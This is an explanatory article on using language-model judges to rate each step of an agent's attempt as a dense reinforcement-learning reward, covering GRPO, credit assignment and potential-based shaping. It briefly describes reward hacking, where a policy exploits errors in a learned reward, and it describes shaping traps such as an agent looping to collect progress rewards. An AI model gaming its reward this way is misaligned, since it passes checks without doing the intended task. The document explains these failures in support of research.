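# Language-model ratings of actions as dense rewards in reinforcement learning

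## What is an action value, and why ask a language model to estimate it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error rather than from examples of correct actions. The agent acts, receives numerical scores for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored higher. Researchers have long used the method for games and robots. Since 2022 they have also used it at scale on large language models, first to produce answers people prefer, and later to improve the models' performance at mathematics, programming and long tasks that involve tools.

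In much of this newer work, the agent receives a reward only at the end, for example for whether its code passes the tests. By then it may have taken fifty steps, and a single number doesn't show which ones mattered. One remedy is to have a second language model, a judge, rate each step. These ratings are meant to approximate the action value, which is the reward the agent can expect after taking a given action.

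### States, actions and values

At each step, the agent is in some state $s$ (the situation it faces) and picks an action $a$. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, returns a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$. The agent chooses actions using its policy $\pi$, which assigns a probability to each action in each state.

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the model itself (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*). Agents that use tools need a larger unit of action. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) treats the model's whole response at each turn as one action, and counts as part of the state things the agent sees only partly, such as the condition of a web page. A turn, or one step of written reasoning, is also about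 the smallest thing a judge can sensibly rate.

The agent's aim is to earn as much as possible over the whole attempt. The return adds up the rewards from step $t$ onwards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Three more definitions follow from the return:

- The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$.
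- The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards.
- The advantage is the difference, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. It measures how much better the action is than what the policy usually does there.

An action value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The advantage of a step is the action value minus the value of the current state, which is $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, averaged over the possible next states if the outcome is random. Xiao and Zhu (2026) use this form in their textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* because it requires learning only one function, $V$, rather than the two that the definition seems to require.

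For example, suppose a task has one state, $s$, and two actions. "Finish" gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. "Wait" gives a reward of 0 and leads back to $s$. The discount factor is 0.9. The best policy is to finish at once, so the best achievable state value, $V^*$, is 1. Finishing has value $Q^*(\text{finish}) = 1$. Waiting once and then acting as well as possible has value $Q^*(\text{wait}) = 0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. The advantage of finishing is therefore 0, and the advantage of waiting is −0.1.

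Those figures hold for an agent that plays perfectly after its first move. With another policy they change, although the task stays the same:

| Policy after the first action | V | Q(finish) | Q(wait) | Advantage of finish | Advantage of wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always finish (the best policy) | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Toss a fair coin each time | 0.91 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Always wait | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

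So the value of waiting is undefined until we specify what the agent will do afterwards. It also depends on the discount $\gamma$. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks for language models set $\gamma = 1$. With that setting, $Q^*(\text{wait})$ is also 1, so the two actions tie and the values don't discourage waiting another round.

In policy gradient methods, which dominate language-model training, each update raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers it for actions with negative advantage, in proportion to the size of the advantage. With good estimates of the advantages, which are hard to get in practice, these updates make the coin-tossing agent in the table more likely to finish and less likely to wait.

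### Fifty steps and one reward

A sparse verifiable reward comes from a mechanical check at the end of an attempt. For example, *DAPO* (2025), an openly released training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a reward of 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known answer and −1 otherwise. Its developers had a language model rewrite the problems so that every answer is a whole number, because whole numbers are easy to check.

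A policy can find and exploit errors in a learned reward model, which is called reward hacking. Yang and colleagues argue that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer fewer things to exploit. Sparse rewards also leave room for solutions nobody thought to prescribe. Yang and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", played by the Go program AlphaGo. But sparse rewards provide a weak signal, and sometimes they produce a model that reaches the right answer for the wrong reasons. Dense rewards, which score the steps along the way, guide the policy more closely but are harder to specify well. Each added component gives the policy something else to exploit, and dense rewards can change which policy is best.

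The weakness of the signal is known as the credit assignment problem, which Marvin Minsky described in 1961. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) restates it as learning the influence of an action on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. The limit on experience matters because a failed attempt reveals little about which steps were wrong. If a task has 50 steps, any mistake causes failure, and the agent gets each step right 98% of the time and continues to the end even after a mistake, it succeeds in about 36% of its attempts. A failed attempt contains 1.6 mistakes on average, so more than 48 of its 50 steps were fine, but the final reward of zero applies equally to all 50.

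*Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) notes that redundant actions in successful attempts get reinforced and useful actions in failed attempts get suppressed. Real tasks are at least as long as the imaginary one. Zhang puts typical agent attempts at 10 to more than 100 turns, and cites one software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Zhang roughly estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about a hundred times worse at 100 turns than in single-turn reasoning.

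The final reward is still a valid training signal. Over enough attempts, good steps appear in successes more often than bad steps do, so averaging over attempts can tell them apart. But learning from such a sparse reward takes many attempts, and each one requires a lot of compute when the agent is a language model.

### GRPO, and the groups that cancel out

The older remedy is to train a second network to predict $V$ at every point of an attempt, and to compute advantages from its predictions. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), long the standard algorithm for language models, does this. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) drops the second network for two reasons. The network is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train to predict accurately at every token, because the reward usually arrives only at the last one.

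The replacement, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, works like this:

1. The policy makes a group of attempts at the same prompt, often 8 or 16 of them.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward $R_i$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward $\mu$ and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, so that attempt $i$ has the advantage $(R_i - \mu)/\sigma$.
4. Every token in the attempt receives that same advantage, and the update raises or lowers the tokens' probabilities accordingly, within limits on how far one update can go.

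Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, with rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two successes each get an advantage of about 1.73 and the six failures about −0.58. The group average estimates $V$ at the starting point, which is what the policy usually earns on this prompt. GRPO has no estimate of $V$ for the middle of an attempt, so step 3 and step 47 of an attempt receive the same credit.

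If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so the numerators and the standard deviation are all zero and the formula gives zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the standard practice of setting the advantage to zero in that case. Eight successes give the same result. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves more generally that, with right-or-wrong rewards and $k$ successes in $G$ attempts, the update equals the average direction that favours the successes minus the average direction that favours the failures, multiplied by $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. That multiplier is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when all attempts succeed or all fail. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that a group with identical rewards therefore produces no correction even if every response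 is unsafe. Only the penalty for drifting away from a reference model still acts.

Unanimous groups, in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, are common. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts is unanimous with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, this is under 1% if the policy solves the problem half the time, but 66% if it solves it one time in twenty. On Big-Math, a set of about 215,000 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight.

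*DAPO* discards the unanimous groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. When this step was added to its other changes, the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 42 to 50. Filtering keeps unanimous groups from taking up space in the batch, but the policy still learns nothing from problems it never solves. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) suggests that these all-failed problems do the most harm, and reports a correlation of −0.86 between their share and relative performance across training checkpoints. This correlation is hard to interpret, since a weaker model will fail more problems whatever the cause of its weakness.

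Rating individual steps could in principle solve this problem. An agent may fail to repair a program because it found the bug but got the fix wrong, or because it never opened the right file. The test suite gives both attempts a zero. A judge could tell them apart, but only experiments can show whether this speeds up learning.

### Why a language model might do the job

A judge is a language model prompted or trained to score another model's actions or answers. In the simplest setup, its prompt contains the task, the history so far, the latest action and a request for a number.

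A language model can guess an action's value on the first attempt, before the policy has ever succeeded at the task. A value network can't, because it learns which situations are promising from the returns of past attempts, and those returns are all the same until the policy succeeds. The language model has already trained on textbooks, manuals, bug reports and arguments about how to do things, which contain a great deal about what actions tend to lead to. Given a written description of the finish-or-wait task, a competent model can work out the values 1 and 0.9 by algebra, while a policy that learns by trial has to choose "finish" by chance at least once before it gets any reward. Zhang considers this use of a language model as critic a capability with no direct counterpart in classical reinforcement learning.

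Language models can help estimate action values in several ways. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a language model after an attempt is over to refine the estimated action values of the steps. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) describes AgentPRM, a process reward model (a model trained to score intermediate steps) that evaluates an agent's actions by their promise and their progress towards the goal. But relying on a language model's general knowledge has drawbacks. Yang and colleagues list a bias towards longer answers, sensitivity to the order of the options, and poor reliability on factually complex tasks.

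### What does the number mean?

When a language-model judge scores a step from 0 to 10, the score could mean at least three things: that the step is correct, that it looks good, or that it makes success more likely.

An agent looking for a bug might spend a turn adding comments and clearer names to a function in a file unrelated to the fault. The edit is correct and looks careful, but it doesn't raise the chance of success, and may lower it if the agent has a limited number of turns. If the agent later deletes everything it has written and starts again, that could be the best action of the whole attempt, even though it looks terrible.

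Only the third meaning corresponds to an action value. When the final reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discount, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the attempt succeeds if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows policy $\pi$. Strictly, "success is likely after this step" describes the action value, while "this step made success more likely than usual" describes the advantage. In the finish-or-wait task, waiting breaks no rule and the agent can still earn the reward afterward, so a judge of correctness could give both actions full marks and miss the 0.1 difference between them. A judge that favors caution might even prefer waiting.

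The confusion comes from how researchers build step scorers. For the PRM800K training dataset, people labelled each step of written solutions to mathematics problems. Math-Shepherd, a later method, samples several continuations from a step and marks the step as correct if enough of them reach the right answer. The human labels record whether a step is sound, whereas the sampled labels record how often a particular policy succeeds from that step, which is close to an action value. Models trained on either kind of label are called process reward models.

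Some developers are careful about the difference. *RELACE* (2026) scores a step by comparing how probable the action is with and without knowledge of the outcome, and states that the scores represent "retrospective relevance rather than causal contribution". Zhang wants everyone to be this explicit, and classes judges' scores as proxies unless someone has calibrated them against what happens when an agent actually continues from that point or acts differently.

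A proof in the same survey shows why the transcript alone may not be enough to tell which action is better. Suppose a hidden coin flip determines the situation, the agent's action always happens to match the coin, and every attempt succeeds. The records never show what the other action would have earned after the same flip. They are equally consistent with either action being better on average, so no method that uses only the history, the action and the outcome can determine which one is. A language-model judge reading the transcript has the same evidence, plus whatever its training included about how such situations work.

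## How does a judge's rating become a training signal?

A judge produces text, but a training update requires a number for each step. The system's designer must choose how to get a number from the judge and where to use it in the learning algorithm. For instance, a score of 7 out of 10 could serve as the reward for the step, or as an initial estimate of the step's value that later experience overwrites.

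### Asking for a number

The easiest way to get a rating is to prompt a language model for one directly. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) described a task and a situation to a language model, then asked it for an analysis, followed by a score from 0 to 5, with higher scores for more progress towards the goal. They trained a separate agent on those scores.

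A short scale produces many ties, and GRPO learns only from differences within a group. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures this with a tie rate, the share of pairs in a group with identical rewards. In its example, six of eight responses score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. The rewards differ, so the group still produces an update. But 15 of its 28 pairs tie, and the policy learns nothing about which of the six responses at 0.8 was best.

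A probability-weighted score breaks many of these ties. Just before a language model writes its score, it assigns a probability $p(k)$ to each possible score $k$. Instead of taking the most likely score, the system can take the average:

$$J = \sum_k k \, p(k)$$

Suppose the judge assigns 60% probability to a score of 7 and 40% to a 6 for one action, and 60% to a 7 and 40% to a 9 for another. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 6.6 and 7.8. Computing the average takes no extra calls to the judge, but it requires access to the probabilities, which not every commercial model provides. It may also add little when the judge reasons at length before scoring, because nearly all the probability may then be on one score.

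### Asking for a comparison

A judge can also rank several candidate actions for the same state, which avoids the need for a scale that means the same thing in every task. But the agent then has to propose extra actions at each step, most of which it never takes. A ranking also doesn't show how good the actions are, since the best of four bad actions still comes first. Some systems use such comparisons without any training. For example, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) scores up to nine candidate actions per step while the agent works.

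Klissarov and colleagues got their best results from pairwise preferences. They took pairs of observations at random from past attempts and asked the judge which one showed more progress, with "no preference" as an option. They then trained a reward model $r$ on the answers. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the scores of two observations into the probability that the judge prefers $o_1$ to $o_2$:

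$$P(o_1 \succ o_2) = \frac{e^{r(o_1)}}{e^{r(o_1)} + e^{r(o_2)}}$$

If the judge prefers $o_1$ three times out of four, the best-fitting score for $o_1$ is about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3) higher than the score for $o_2$. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves them unchanged. The scores therefore have no natural zero, which can cause trouble when an agent collects them at every step and some attempts last longer than others. Each score is also assigned to a situation rather than an action, so the scores are more like state values than action values.

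The study compared preferences with three other sources of reward: direct scores, reward functions that a language model wrote as code, and the similarity between the current situation and a description of the goal. It tested them on web pages (MiniWob-Hard), the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack and a simulated robot arm (MetaWorld). The agents got no reward from the environment. Preferences were the only method that worked in all four settings. Direct scores did nearly as well on the short web tasks but much worse on NetHack. Agents trained on preferences averaged 89.9 on a normalised scale, against 86.3 for agents trained on rewards that people had designed. For that comparison, however, the researchers had to fine-tune the judge for the robot arm. With the original judge, the agent had succeeded at one robot task only 15% of the time.

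The researchers also let GPT-4o choose actions itself, and it matched the preference-trained agents only on the web tasks. The comparison is uneven because those agents were trained on the tasks and GPT-4o was not. In a follow-up with a million training samples, a language model fine-tuned on expert demonstrations succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 72% for an agent trained on preferences. But the fine-tuned model needed the demonstrations and about 350 times as much computation.

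For Wordle, the researchers programmed a near-optimal player and measured its state values by simulation. The scores derived from the judge's preferences correlated almost perfectly with those values. When the researchers changed the meaning of the game's colour code, the correlation became very poor. It recovered once they added hints about the new rules to the prompt. The judge rated well because it already knew Wordle from its training data, and an unfamiliar task would need at least a good written description.

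### Checking subgoals and marking passages

A judge can check whether the agent has reached a specific subgoal instead of judging progress in general. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL*, proposed CALM, in which a language model splits a task into subgoals and checks after each move whether the agent has just achieved one. Each "yes" gives the agent an extra reward of 1.

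The researchers tested how well models could check whether a move achieved a subgoal, but did no reinforcement learning. They used 256 moves from a small dungeon game in which the player has to pick up a key and unlock a door. The moves were split about evenly between picking up the key, unlocking the door and doing neither. The researchers compared the answers of several open-weight models with a person's answers, using the F1 score, which falls with both missed subgoals and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The best model scored 0.78 when the prompt named the two subgoals, and Llama 3 70B scored 0.83 when the models had to come up with subgoals themselves.

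Those numbers are less impressive than they look, because two-thirds of the moves did achieve a subgoal, and a judge that always answered yes would score 0.80 by the same formula. When Llama 3 70B used its own subgoals and saw the full game screen, it reported a success on 66 of the 85 moves where the person saw none. Some of these may have been reasonable subgoals that weren't on the person's list, such as finding the key. But an agent early in training makes many moves that achieve nothing, and this judge would reward most of them. When the prompt named the subgoals, the same model reported only 3 false successes but missed 86 of the 171 real ones. Missed successes are probably less harmful for training than false ones, because a missed subgoal just leaves the reward as sparse as it was.

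In *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024) used a critic model as a judge to pick out the passages that helped or hurt in the policy's finished text. In one task, continuing a text in a positive tone, each token in a positive passage earned +1 and each token in a negative passage −1. The system multiplied these scores by a weight between 0.1 and 0.5, depending on the task, and added them to the task's own reward, which was given at the last token.

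With GPT-2 as the policy and GPT-3.5 as the critic, this method beat PPO with the final reward alone on all three tasks. The chance of at least one toxic text in 25 samples fell from 4.4% to 0.7%. The share of positive continuations after negative prompts rose from 43% to 59%, and human raters preferred the method's summaries. When Cao and colleagues gave scores to random tokens at the same rate, the gain disappeared, which is good evidence that it came from the critic's choice of passages. In the toxicity task, with Llama 2 as both policy and critic, the method also did better for the same total computation.

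Toxicity is easy for a critic to judge, though, because the offending words are in the text. A step in a debugging session can be harder to judge, because whether step 12 was a mistake may depend on what happens at step 40.

### What goes into the prompt, and what it costs

A judge that gets only the task, the history, the current state and the action has to predict what the action will lead to. CALM's judge also gets the state after the action. Cao and colleagues' critic gets the whole finished text, and optionally the final reward. A developer who has a reference answer can also give it to the judge, so that the judge can compare against it instead of working out the solution.

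Knowing the outcome makes rating an action easier, but it also changes what the rating measures. An action's value is an average over everything that could have happened next, while a judge with the full record knows what did happen. A reckless command that worked by luck will therefore look better to that judge than it was.

More material in the prompt can also make a judge less accurate. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied judges for agents that operate a computer through its screen. They used 123 attempts in which one screenshot was enough to tell whether the agent had succeeded, and they always showed the judge that screenshot. As they added other screenshots from the same attempt, the judge's F1 score fell from 68 to 61 out of 100, and it accepted more failed attempts. Adding meaningless images of the same size did not have this effect, so the competing detail in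 the extra screenshots caused the drop, not the added length.

The methods also differ in cost. The table gives the number of judge calls for one GRPO group of eight attempts with 50 steps each:

| Method | Judge calls during training | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| A number for each step | 400 | Each prompt repeats the history so far |
| A probability-weighted number for each step | 400 | Needs access to token probabilities |
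| A ranking of four candidate actions at each step | 400 | 1,200 extra actions to generate |
| Preferences fitted to a reward model | None | Many comparisons beforehand; a smaller model then scores each step |
| A yes/no subgoal check at each step | 400 | Short prompts, if the judge gets only one transition |
| Scores for all parts of a finished attempt | 8 | Long prompts, and no rating until the attempt ends |

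Fitting a reward model to preferences collected in advance avoids calling the judge during training, but those preferences can become outdated. When Klissarov and colleagues rewrote the prompt to encourage exploration in NetHack, training collapsed with preferences from old attempts. It worked only when the judge kept comparing new attempts during training. The judge also had to compare sequences of observations, since a single observation doesn't show whether the agent is repeating itself.

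The delay a judge adds can matter as much as its price. In *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), computing step-level advantages without a judge adds about two seconds, or 0.8%, to each training iteration. When Wan and colleagues ran their judge after each attempt ended, overhead took up about 18 of the 58 seconds in an average round of interaction, mostly waiting for the judge. They cut the overhead to 8 seconds by doing part of the judging while the attempt was still running.

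### Five places to put the rating

The developer has five main options for how the learning algorithm uses the judge's rating. Here, $J_t$ is the rating of step $t$ and $w$ is a weight the developer chooses.

- Add it to the step's reward: $r'_t = r_t + wJ_t$. The rating becomes part of the return, so it also affects the credit that earlier steps receive. CALM and Cao and colleagues do this.
- Use it as the step's advantage: $\hat{A}_t = J_t - b$, where $b$ is a baseline such as the average rating. The rating then directly changes the probability of its own step and no other. It can also supplement the advantage $A_i$ that GRPO gives to the whole attempt, as in $\hat{A}_{i,t} = A_i + w(J_{i,t} - b)$.
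- Use it as a potential and reward the change: $r'_t = r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$. Here $\Phi(s)$ is the judge's rating of a state, and the agent earns the discounted difference between the new state's rating and the old one's. Without discounting, an agent that leaves a state and comes back to it has gained nothing.
- Write it into the Q-values: $Q_0(s,a) = J(s,a)$. Many game and robot agents keep an estimate of each action's value and pick the action with the highest one. The judge supplies the initial estimates, or a target for them during training, and the agent goes on learning from the task's own reward.
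- Maximise it alone, one step at a time: $a_t = \arg\max_a J(s_t,a)$. In training, this means replacing the reward with $J_t$ and setting $\gamma = 0$. The agent never accepts a lower rating now for a higher one later, so any foresight has to come from the judge.

Klissarov and colleagues describe a formula in which a parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent relies on the judge. If $h(s)$ is the judge's estimate of a state's value, the agent trains on the reward $r + (1-\lambda)\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')]$ with the discount factor $\lambda\gamma$. At $\lambda = 1$, the agent ignores the judge and trains on the original task. At $\lambda = 0$, the discount factor is zero, so the agent maximises the immediate reward plus the judge's estimate for the next state, and relies on the judge for everything beyond the next step.

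The advantage option has become popular for language-model agents because it fits easily into GRPO. The step-level term doesn't have to come from a judge. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) writes the 2025 method GiGPO in this form, with a term that compares what happened after several attempts reached the same state. *TRCA* (2026) instead uses rubrics (written scoring criteria) to assign credit to each transition.

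### Q-values from GPT-4o

Wu (2024), in *From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping*, tried the Q-value option on simulated robots and drones. GPT-4o didn't rate actions as the agent took them. It received a code template, a description of the environment and a configuration file, and wrote a program that produced examples of states and actions with a value for each. Actions worth trying got positive values, and actions to avoid got zero or negative ones. After 5,000 steps of exploration, the system trained the agent's Q-network $Q_\theta$ to match these values by minimising the squared error:

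$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[(J(s,a) - Q_\theta(s,a))^2\right]$$

It also pushed the policy directly towards the recommended actions and away from the others. From then on, the agent learned from the environment's reward alone.

Wu argues that this makes mistakes by the language model harmless in the long run, because experience corrects them. Suppose that in the finish-or-wait task the initial values are 0.95 for waiting and 0.5 for finishing, the agent always picks the action with the higher value, and each update replaces the old estimate. Every wait multiplies the value of waiting by 0.9. After seven waits it is below 0.5, so the agent tries finishing and learns that its value is 1. But experience only corrects the values of actions that the agent tries. If the initial value of finishing is 0, the value of waiting never drops that low, and the agent waits forever unless it sometimes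 acts at random.

On 20 tasks, Wu's agents improved on the best standard algorithm for each task by an average of 17%, measured by how quickly they reached 80% of peak performance. They improved on TD3, the algorithm they were built on, by 55%. On four robot-arm tasks, their peak performance was on average 254% higher than the best result from reward functions written by a language model. One of those methods, Eureka, is meant to refine its reward functions over several rounds, but Wu ran it for only one.

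The system also started 20 agents and dropped the weaker half early on, which inflates the average but doesn't explain most of the gain. Plain TD3 failed to converge on three of the four robot-arm tasks within a million steps, while TD3 with GPT-4o's values converged on all four even without dropping any agents. It is unclear how much the Q-values themselves contributed, because Wu didn't test them separately from the direct push on the policy.

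### From small agents to computer use

CALM, Cao and colleagues' critic, Q-shaping and the first version of Klissarov and colleagues' study all date from 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. Their judges were models such as GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and GPT-4o, and their policies mostly played games, moved simulated robots or wrote short texts. In more recent work, the policy is usually a language model that acts over many turns. Q-shaping has no obvious place in GRPO training, which doesn't use a Q-network, but bonus rewards and step-level advantages carry over easily.

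In SeekJudge, a good example of the newer work, the judge is a single 9-billion-parameter model that Wan and colleagues trained for four roles. While the agent works, the Condense role records what each action changed on the screen, and the Ground role identifies the button or field that the action hit. After the attempt, the Seek role reads these notes and can query the Analyze role about individual screenshots for up to eight rounds. It then scores the attempt from 0 to 100 on seven scales, such as how much of the task the agent completed, and assigns each step to one of nine classes.

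A small statistical model turns the seven scores into one score for the attempt, $S_i$. A fixed table turns the classes into step scores. A step that completes a subgoal gets +0.15, undoing an earlier mistake gets +0.05, a routine step gets 0, and a wrong action that spoils the result gets −0.15. The reward for an attempt with $N_i$ steps is:

$$R_i = S_i + \frac{2}{N_i}\sum_{k=1}^{N_i} S_{i,k}$$

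The step scores can raise or lower the reward by at most 0.3. GRPO then gives every step of the attempt the same advantage, so the training signal is one number per attempt even though the judge rates each step.

Wan and colleagues trained two models on three groups of computer tasks, using either SeekJudge's reward or the tasks' own scripted checks. On new tasks, graded with the scripted checks, the agents trained with SeekJudge had a success rate 3.3 percentage points higher on average (standard error 1.15 points) and did better in five of the six combinations of model and task group. The agents trained on the scripted checks did better on the training tasks. SeekJudge wasn't entirely independent of those checks, because the researchers had fitted its attempt score to about 1,000 attempts labeled with them. When they repeated the training without that fit in one combination, the agents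 trained with SeekJudge still did better by 6 points.

The step scores seemed to help in that same combination. Test success was 33.6% with the attempt score alone and 38.8% with the average step score added. Results varied by about 2 points between repeated runs, so the 5-point gap is encouraging but not conclusive.

The researchers also tried giving each step its own credit. They added each step's score to the attempt's reward and normalised the results over all the steps in the group, so that higher-scoring steps got higher advantages. Compared with the default version, test success changed by between −10.0 and +10.3 points, and the average was 3.4 points lower for one model and almost the same for the other. The judge's errors on single steps may be one reason. On 278 attempts with human labels, it found only a third of the wrong steps, and more than half of the steps it flagged were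 fine. Averaging over an attempt cancels out some of these errors, but when each step gets its own credit, a wrong label rewards a bad action or penalises a good one.

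## When does adding ratings change which policy is best?

Even a judge that makes no mistakes can ruin training if the developer adds its ratings to the reward in the wrong way.

### A perfect judge in the finish-or-wait task

In the finish-or-wait task, where only finishing earns a reward, the true action values under the best policy are 1 for finishing and 0.9 for waiting. Suppose a judge's ratings equal these values and the developer adds them to the reward at each step. An agent that finishes at once now earns 1 + 1 = 2, while one that waits forever earns 0.9 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. Waiting $n$ times and then finishing earns $9 - 7 \times 0.9^n$, which increases with every extra wait, so the best policy is now never to finish.

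Waiting has an action value of 0.9 only because the agent can still collect the reward of 1 afterwards. Adding the action value at every step counts that same future reward repeatedly, even if the agent never collects it.

A small weight on the ratings doesn't reliably solve this. With weight $w$, finishing earns $1 + w$ and waiting forever earns $9w$, so waiting earns more when $w$ is above 1/8. Without discounting, which is the usual setting for language models, any positive weight is enough. If the agent then has a limit of 50 turns, its best plan is to wait 49 times and finish on the last turn.

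Finishing the task is still best if we instead add each action's advantage or the discounted change in a potential, which is the judge's score for a state. In the table, the potential is 1 at $s$ and 0 once the task has ended.

| Added to each reward | For finishing | For waiting | Total for finishing at once | Total for waiting forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Action value | 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 9 |
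| Advantage | 0 | −0.1 | 1 | −1 |
| Change in potential | −1 | −0.1 | 0 | −1 |

Adding advantages doesn't change the best policy here because the judge is perfect. If it rated waiting at +0.2 instead of −0.1, waiting forever would earn 2 and finishing only 1. With potentials, the best policy stays the same even when the judge makes much larger errors. If the judge gave $s$ a potential of −5 instead of 1, finishing would earn 6 and waiting forever 5. Finishing earns exactly 1 more than waiting forever whatever potential $s$ has.

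Agents also fall into such traps in less artificial tasks. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for progress. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) recount in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* that the agent learned to ride in a loop, collecting the progress reward forever.

### Why potentials cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that potentials are safe in general. Let $\Phi$ be any function that assigns a number to each state. The shaping reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

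$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

and the agent trains on $r + F$. The proof adds up the shaping rewards over an attempt of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The term for each state between the first and the last is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so these terms cancel. If the term for the last state is zero, shaping changes the return by $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent does. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of all policies stays the same. Starting the same sum from a later state $s$ gives $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$, where $Q'$ is the action value with shaping.

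This also explains why adding perfect advantages to the reward is safe. An advantage is $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, averaged over next states, so adding it doubles the reward and adds a change in the potential $V$. Neither affects which policy is best. A judge's errors in rating advantages, however, are generally not changes in any potential, so they may not cancel and can change the best policy.

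The cancellation depends on several conditions:

- The potential must be a function of the state. For a language-model agent whose state is the transcript so far, a judge that reads the transcript up to that point qualifies. A judge that has seen how the attempt ended doesn't, because its score for the opening state can then differ between attempts.
- A state must have the same score when the agent arrives and when it leaves. If the judge's answers vary from call to call, the system should ask once per state and store the score.
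- The shaping reward must use the same discount factor as the return. If a developer uses 0.99 in $F$ but the trainer adds up rewards without discounting, each intermediate state leaves behind a penalty of 1% of its potential. Over 50 steps with potentials around 0.5, that makes a penalty of about 0.25 for taking so long.
- The term for the last state must vanish. In a task that never ends, it does so if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In a task that ends, every terminal state needs a potential of zero.

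*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of shaping methods, credits the rule that the potential must be zero at terminal states to later work by Grześ (2017) rather than to the original theorem. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) adds that the potential must also be zero when training cuts an attempt off after a fixed number of steps, which matters for agents with a turn limit.

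A judge that scores every state will also score the last one, so the terminal rule is easy to break by accident. Suppose there is no discounting and one policy solves 50% of its tasks but leaves messy final states that the judge scores at 0.2. Another solves only 30% but leaves neat final states that score 0.9. Ignoring the shared starting term, the first policy earns 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 on average and the second earns 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2. Training would therefore favor the neater policy even though it solves fewer tasks.

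Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if the designer knows nothing about how the environment works, potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward guaranteed to preserve the best policy, apart from rescaling the reward. Other additions can still be safe in a particular task. For example, adding the action values with a weight of 0.1 doesn't change the best policy in the finish-or-wait task with its discount of 0.9, but it might in other tasks.

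### Potentials as starting values

An agent that stores Q-values can get the effect of potential-based shaping more simply, by adding the potential $\Phi(s)$ to its initial Q-values. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two agents that use Q-learning, which repeatedly moves the estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$. One agent receives the task's reward plus the shaping reward and starts with estimates $Q_0(s,a)$. The other receives only the task's reward but starts with $Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$.

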